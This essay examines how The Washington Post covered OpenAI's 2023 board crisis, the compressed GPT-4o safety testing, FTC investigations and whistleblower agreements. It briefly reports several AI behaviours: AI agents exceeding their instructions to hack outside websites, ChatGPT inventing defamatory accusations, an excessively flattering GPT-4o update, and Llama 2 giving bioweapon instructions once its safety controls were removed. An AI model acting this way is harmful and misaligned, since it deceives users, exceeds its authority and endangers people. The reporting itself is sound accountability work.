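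On Friday 17 November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman in a video call. The four directors responsible were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. They said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples, so reporters had to work out what the board meant.

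The next day De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023), in *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*, described a power struggle between Altman, who was pushing to commercialise the technology, and Sutskever, who worried about OpenAI's commitments to safety. They attributed this account to "people familiar with the matter", without saying how many there were or whose side they were on. They wrote in their own voice that the split mirrored a larger one between a race to dominate the market and "a near-religious movement" to keep AI under human control.

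One anonymous source said that some employees thought Altman's focus on consumer products and revenue conflicted with the company's mission. Sutskever had recently predicted on a podcast that there could be "data centers that are much smarter than people" within five to 10 years. This shows that the two men had different priorities, but not that the difference led to the firing.

The article gave less evidence about the other three directors. The reporters wrote that all three were closer to the movement against existential risk than to the business of scaling a company. They cited Toner and McCauley's involvement in AI safety and the money their employers received from Open Philanthropy. For D'Angelo, they cited only his hope that OpenAI would not become one of the five biggest technology companies, which he could hold without fearing human extinction.

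The article also included the best evidence against its framing. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told employees in a memo that the decision was not a response to "anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Lightcap was not a director and had an obvious interest in reassuring staff and customers, but he and his colleagues had been speaking to the board about its reasons. The reporters quoted the memo well below their description of the power struggle, though they acknowledged near the top that the cause was still in question.

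Other outlets gave the same explanation. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) traced the conflict to disagreements over how fast Altman was commercialising AI, while acknowledging that the full story was unknown. Columbia Journalism Review examined a rival theory that the firing was connected to a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning. Several sources later cast doubt on that theory.

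### The December account

Altman was back within five days. More than 95 percent of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter demanding his return, though some self-identified employees described intense peer pressure to sign, according to Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior*.

On 8 December Tiku published a different explanation, excerpted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Leaders Warned of Abusive Behavior before Sam Altman’s Firing* (2023). She reported that complaints to the board that autumn from a small number of senior leaders were "a major factor" in the firing. They alleged that Altman had been psychologically abusive and had set employees against one another. One employee said that he became hostile after receiving critical feedback. Several directors also thought he had lied to them during a campaign to remove Toner, who had published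 a paper critical of OpenAI.

Tiku's sources were two anonymous people familiar with the board's thinking. They could explain what had influenced the directors, but they gave one side's reasons and relayed the employees' allegations second-hand. She reported that the directors themselves had not described Altman's behavior as abusive. The same day, BNN Bloomberg (2023), also citing a person familiar with the directors' thinking, reported similar complaints and employees' fear of repercussions if Altman found out. Altman wrote on X that there had been "real misunderstandings" between him and the board.

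Tiku wrote that the firing had been "[i]nitially cast as a clash over the safe development of artificial intelligence", but did not say in that sentence that she and two colleagues had cast it that way three weeks earlier. She was more cautious this time, writing that the board was "at least partially" motivated by the sense that Altman's behaviour would make him impossible to oversee.

### Later evidence about the firing

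Later accounts supported Tiku's report that senior leaders complained about Altman. In March 2024, Mike Isaac of the New York Times reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had approached the board with concerns in the weeks before it fired Altman (Isaac, 2024). In a podcast interview that May, Toner said two executives had reported psychological abuse, according to Windows Central's *An ex-OpenAI board member says reports of psychological abuse*. She added that employees were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics, Quartz reported.

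The strongest evidence came from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, because the witnesses were under oath. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had given the board a 52-page document on Altman's conduct. At the trial in May 2026, he confirmed that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and had considered removing him for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

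Their accounts are not independent, though, because Sutskever got most of the screenshots in his document from Murati. Murati had complained about Altman but did not want him gone. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing and supported his return because she feared the company would fall apart.

The November story of a struggle over the speed of commercialisation has less support. After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firing resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Toner also denied that a technological advance had frightened the directors, Fortune (2024) reported. At the trial, she said there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty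 and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026).

But some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about "the small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI, so the directors could not tell how well these worked. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* reported that OpenAI rejected her account by pointing to the WilmerHale review. According to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, Murati later testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe him. Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises, also links the board's distrust to what Altman told it about safety reviews.

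Toner's statements and the review's conclusion are compatible. A director can believe that a company's current products are harmless and still refuse to keep a chief executive who misreports how the company checks them. The board was meant to ensure that OpenAI developed AI safely, and it depended on Altman for much of its information. So distrust was the immediate cause of the firing, and it mattered so much partly because of safety. Reuters reported that Sutskever made this connection in court when he said that Altman's behaviour did not serve several goals, including safe AGI.

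Distrust was not the same as concern about safety, however, because setting executives against one another would trouble any company's board. Toner and McCauley also had a motive to stress safety afterwards, because protecting the public is a more sympathetic reason for a failed firing than falling out with the boss. Tiku's explanation was closer to the truth than the November explanation, but her contrast with a "clash over the safe development" of AI made distrust and safety sound more separate than they were.

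The November article has held up better as a description of OpenAI than as an explanation of the firing. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there, testified that the company had shifted its focus from research toward products, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She also testified that she worried the directors who joined after Altman's return had less experience with safety. She left after OpenAI told her in late 2024 that it was dissolving her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI.

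The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's conversion, so the verdict does not settle why the board fired Altman. The structure that had let the board fire him had already changed. In 2025, according to California Insider, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and the nonprofit received a 26 percent stake in it.

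### The testing of GPT-4o

In December 2023, a month after the firing, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing its most powerful models. It defined a catastrophe as an event that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. Staff were to score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every area once safeguards were in place.

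GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was the first big test of these rules. On 12 July the Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush testing to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Its sources were three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe to release, and said, "We basically failed at the process."

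The party is weak evidence of recklessness, since companies often plan celebrations along with launches. The schedule is stronger evidence, because testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints. A member of the Preparedness team whom OpenAI put forward to answer the Post, also anonymously, confirmed this. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its whole approach.

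He also described preparations that fit poorly with the Post's own statement that OpenAI had treated the protocol as "an afterthought". In April he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have little time.

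The fallback plan made the fixed date less dangerous, because OpenAI would not have had to choose between cancelling the launch and releasing a risky model if the tests went badly. But the plan would have protected the public only if the testers found the problem within the week. Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman, denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said the company had held back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work, and promised more time for testing in future.

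In the Post's quotations, none of the three sources claimed that GPT-4o was dangerous, and the article reported that employees had expected it to pass its safety tests. Rushed testing does not make a model unsafe, since a model too weak to help anyone build a weapon is harmless however briefly a company tests it. Lengthy testing does not guarantee safety either, because a dangerous model can pass badly designed tests. But haste makes a pass less reliable, because testers have less time to look for hidden abilities and reviewers have less time to question the results. It also sets a precedent for later models, which staff may have less reason to expect to pass.

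David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert witness in Musk's suit, drew the same distinction. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, but his reasoning does not depend on which side hired him. A board that judged safety reviews only by whether disaster followed would not discover a bad review until after the disaster.

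Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned days after the launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and by July the company had moved the team's work to other departments. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work. These statements make the anonymous accounts in the Post's article more credible, although Leike and Saunders were criticising the company's general direction and not the week of tests.

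In August 2024 OpenAI published its results for GPT-4o. It rated the model medium for persuasion and low in the other three areas, which permitted the release. The employees' prediction was therefore right according to the company's own tests and criteria.

The most serious accusations later made against GPT-4o concerned a different kind of harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model excessively flattering. That August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before killing himself, sued the company, alleging among other things that it had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. The framework's four areas did not cover self-harm or emotional dependence on a chatbot, so longer testing for catastrophic risks would probably not have revealed either problem.

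## Regulation: promises, investigations and whistleblowers

No American law required OpenAI to test GPT-4o or to follow its own Preparedness Framework when testing it. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in 2023 or 2024, so the Post's policy reporters mostly covered substitutes, including an investigation under older consumer law, a set of company promises and an executive order that the next president could cancel. The risks an article named depended heavily on which substitute it covered.

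### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI

On 13 July 2023 the Post revealed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI. Zakrzewski (2023) based *The FTC is investigating whether ChatGPT harms consumers* on a 20-page civil investigative demand, a legal order to hand over records. Without attributing the judgment to a source, she called the demand the "most potent regulatory threat to date" to OpenAI's US business. Other outlets, including PBS in *ChatGPT company probed over consumer protection issues* (2023), credited the Post with the story.

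The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had damaged people's reputations or failed to protect their data. It asked the company for complaints about false or disparaging statements, research on how well consumers understood the chatbot's unreliability, and records of a March 2023 bug that exposed some users' payment details and chat histories. It also asked when OpenAI had held back a model because of safety risks, but the article does not mention human extinction.

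Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, was suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had allegedly invented an embezzlement case against him. The chatbot had also made up a sexual harassment accusation against a lawyer and cited a Post article that did not exist.

An updated version, The Washington Post's *FTC investigates OpenAI over data leak and ChatGPT's inaccuracy* (2023), added a dispute over the agency's powers. At a House hearing that day, a Republican congressman asked the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, what authority she had over disparaging statements, since libel is usually handled under state law. Khan replied that libel was not her focus, but that misusing private information to train AI could count as fraud or deception. Adam Kovacevich, who ran an industry coalition, agreed that the FTC could police data security but doubted it could police ChatGPT's answers. His doubt was reasonable, because the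 article's most vivid examples were possible cases of defamation. Walters lost his defamation case in May 2025.

Altman promised to cooperate and complained about the leak. More than three years later, the investigation has had no known outcome, so it has turned out to be less of a threat to OpenAI than it first appeared.

The FTC has since opened another investigation, into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers. It confirmed this on 30 September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The report mentioned recent cases of AI agents going beyond their instructions and hacking outside websites. In October the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Washenko (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

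### Altman's testimony and Schumer's forum

Altman first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023. Because the hearing was public, the Post's exclusive material was about events around it. In *CEO behind ChatGPT warns Congress AI could cause 'harm to the world'*, Zakrzewski, Lima and Oremus reported that about 60 lawmakers had attended Altman's private dinner the night before, according to an unnamed guest. They also wrote, without attributing the judgement to a source, that his "rosy reception" at the hearing showed that a "charm offensive" had succeeded.

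Altman warned the senators about personalised disinformation and emotional manipulation. He proposed independent expert audits, tests of whether models could start acting on their own, and a new agency to set standards. He was less forthcoming about rules that would have constrained OpenAI's existing business, and avoided committing the company to disclose its training data or to get artists' consent before using their work. Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had dismissed the claims about LaMDA, also testified, saying that companies' missions can "drift" when so much money is at stake.

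The article left out an important part of Altman's proposal, that the agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw a licence. He later moved away from that position, telling senators in May 2025 that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). By June 2026 he was asking Congress to pay for testing models without giving the government authority to block them, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. The change supports Marcus's warning, although Washington's politics had also changed.

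The Post's June 2023 report on lobbying attributed the friendly hearing to private access. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in a passage the institute republished that executives were encouraging the idea that AI was too hard for Congress to grasp. She called this "a convenient narrative" that moved accountability from elected officials to the industry. Truthdig's *Media Refuses to Hold Lawmakers Accountable on AI Regulation* accused news outlets of spreading the same idea by treating AI rules as a technical matter rather than a moral one. The charge is only partly fair to the Post, which stressed lawmakers' lack of expertise but also quoted West's objection to that emphasis.

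On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the first of his private forums on AI. The Post's account, which the Press Herald reprinted, relied on statements to reporters, prepared remarks and two anonymous people familiar with the meeting. More than 20 executives and advocates raised their hands when Schumer asked whether the government should intervene, but the reporters noted little agreement on what Congress should do. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that senators could not ask questions in the morning session.

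The forum covered a wider range of risks than the hearing had:

- Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said that his team had spent $800 and a few hours removing the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such information online.
- Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO union federation, said that workers feared lower pay and lost jobs.
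- Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, tried to turn the discussion from AI that works too well to AI that fails. She pointed out that GPT-4's good score on a medical school entrance exam did not make it fit for use in hospitals.

In May 2024 Schumer's group published a policy road map, but no comprehensive law followed.

### The White House pledge and Biden's order

Leading AI companies began making voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Zakrzewski reported the first seven signatories on 21 July in *Top Tech Firms Sign White House Pledge To Mitigate AI Risks* (2023). The companies agreed to let independent experts test their systems before release, share safety data with the government and academics, and develop ways of labelling AI-generated material. Her sources were the announcement and a senior official who spoke anonymously.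 Because Amazon was one of the seven, the article disclosed that Jeff Bezos owned The Washington Post and that the paper's interim chief executive sat on Amazon's board.

Zakrzewski reported that several signatories had already agreed publicly to similar steps, which undercut the official's claim that the pledge was "pushing the envelope". She called such pledges a "stopgap measure" and quoted Jim Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media as saying that many technology companies do not keep them.

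The Post returned to the pledge a year later in a report, also carried by the Sun Journal, on the rushed testing of GPT-4o. It presented the compressed tests as a reason to doubt the government's "reliance on self-policing". Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies followed their internal policies. OpenAI replied that it had carried out extensive internal and external tests to meet its commitments. The pledge set no minimum length for testing, so a single week could satisfy it, and the episode shows a weakness in the pledge more clearly than a breach by OpenAI.

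President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further. Lima and Zakrzewski (2023) named bias, lost jobs and threats to national security as the concerns behind it. A draft the Post had seen showed that federal agencies would have to monitor the AI they used. The order required companies building the most advanced systems to test them and report the results to the government before release. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that presidents have used in emergencies such as the coronavirus pandemic.

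Biden said he would "make companies prove that their most powerful systems are safe". The order did not do that, because it gave no agency the power to block a system's release. The Post printed his claim without correcting it. However, the full article, which IBJ reprinted as *Biden signs AI executive order, the most expansive regulatory attempt yet*, later quoted an official who said the testing rules probably would "not catch any system currently on the market". It also quoted Ryan Calo, a law professor, who saw the order as a sign of the administration's frustration with Congress.

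Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This was a complaint about rules that might have followed, since the order's testing rules had applied to very little.

Self-policing has outlasted both policies. Trump later signed an order asking companies to give the government their models for testing up to 30 days before full release, but The Next Web reported that they could decline. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that technology leaders signed another self-regulatory accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, the day before the FTC confirmed its new investigation.

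### The order drafted by Trump's allies

In July 2024, during the presidential campaign, the Post obtained a draft AI order by allies of Trump. Its article *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024), which ITPro Today published on 17 July, described a plan for a series of military technology projects, an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models. The plan presented foreign adversaries and regulation as the main dangers.

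The Post focused on who would gain, reporting that more military spending would probably benefit Anduril, Palantir and Scale, contractors whose executives had supported Trump. The draft was strong evidence that someone had written such a plan, but weaker evidence that Trump would adopt it. An anonymous source linked the draft to employees of the America First Policy Institute, a group led by former Trump officials. The institute said the document was not its official position, and the campaign disowned any policy that did not come from Trump or his authorised staff.

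The administration's later actions matched the draft's priorities fairly well but its details poorly. The Republican platform already included revoking Biden's order. In November 2025 the administration launched an AI project that it compared to the Manhattan Project, but *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* (Hendrix, 2025) linked it to an earlier promise to build the world's best scientific datasets, not to a series of weapons programmes. Trump's later testing order made the government responsible for evaluating models, whereas under the draft, industry would have led this work.

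### The editorial page

The Post's news reports on regulation repeatedly discussed the laws that Congress had not passed. Its editorials are separate evidence, and those published after a policy change in February 2025 are a poor guide to the earlier coverage. That month Bezos told the opinion section to defend "personal liberties and free markets", and its editor, David Shipley, resigned. The instruction favours more scepticism of regulation than the reporters had shown, but it did not apply to the newsroom and came after all the articles discussed here.

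### The whistleblowers' letter to the SEC

The article of 13 July 2024 was about whether people inside AI companies could tell the government what they knew. In May, Vox had published restrictive agreements that OpenAI gave to departing employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise OpenAI. In June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public.

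The Washington Post (2024) then reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The article was based on a seven-page letter to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, that referred to the complaint. The letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements were illegal because they

- made employees waive their right to federal whistleblower payments;
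- required the company's consent before employees disclosed information to federal authorities; and
- made no exception to the ban on disparaging OpenAI for people who reported securities violations to the SEC.

Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, added that the agreements threatened employees with prosecution under trade secret laws if they reported violations to the government.

The allegations rested on an SEC rule that forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations. The agency can pay a whistleblower up to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and in September 2023 it fined another privately held company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 for making departing employees waive such payments. The whistleblowers wanted OpenAI to be fined for every improper agreement and to tell all its past and current staff that they could report violations anonymously.

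OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong said that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that the company had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. As the Post quoted it, her statement did not specifically address the waiver of payments or the need for consent.

The article attributed nearly all the allegations to the letter or to Kohn. But its first sentence said that OpenAI had allegedly stopped staff from warning regulators about "grave risks" to humanity, which made the legal claim sound broader than it was. The SEC's rule would protect a warning about biological weapons only if the warning also concerned a possible securities violation, such as misleading investors about safety. The article described no case of OpenAI punishing someone for going to a regulator.

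The Post disclosed that it got the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had campaigned against restrictive agreements for over a decade. It also quoted him as saying that OpenAI's agreements "must change". A politician who wanted action on the subject therefore supplied both the document and a comment on it, though this doesn't make the letter less authentic.

### The senators' letters

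On 22 July 2024 five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wrote to Altman. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) reported that their letter cited the Post's story on GPT-4o. The senators asked OpenAI to explain by 13 August how it was meeting its public commitments on safety, including the White House pledge, and to say whether it would promise not to enforce its nondisparagement agreements. Kohn thought the requests were "not sufficient" to undo the message employees had taken from the contracts. On 1 August Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had cancelled the nondisparagement terms and was arranging to give a government institute early access to its next major model.

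The same day, Grassley (2024) sent his own letter to Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, citing both of the Post's July articles. He wrote that the GPT-4o article had quoted "multiple employees admitting" that the company "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols.

In the article, both words came from one person, the member of the Preparedness team who spoke for OpenAI. He used "squeezed" only to describe the timing, and he denied the other point: "I definitely don't think we skirted on [the tests]." Grassley's letter wrongly attributed the words to several employees and presented his denial as an admission.

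It also said the article had reported that the rushed launch prompted employees to speak out. The Post had mentioned the employees' June open letter just after describing their dismay over the testing, but had not said that the dismay led to the letter.

The Post was not responsible for the misquotation, and Grassley could have supported his concern accurately by citing the article's anonymous critics. The error also had little effect on what he asked for. He requested answers by 15 August on whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced.

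Grassley's office gave the Post the document behind its report on the whistleblowers, and his letter then cited that report. The letter does not independently confirm the report, because both rest on the same allegations.

### Protection for AI workers in 2026

The SEC has not announced any action on the complaint. Kohn told the Post in 2024 that the agency had responded to it, but the reporters could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation.

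The reporting's influence has lasted longer in Congress. In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the measures, write that these protections would cover AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. This would fill the gap left by the SEC's rule. Neither proposal had become law when they wrote in August 2026.

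California's AI safety law, SB 53, already offers whistleblowers some protection. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that it covers safety warnings only when the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who had foreseen the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which physically hurt nobody, might not have qualified. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had also narrowed which workers the law protects.
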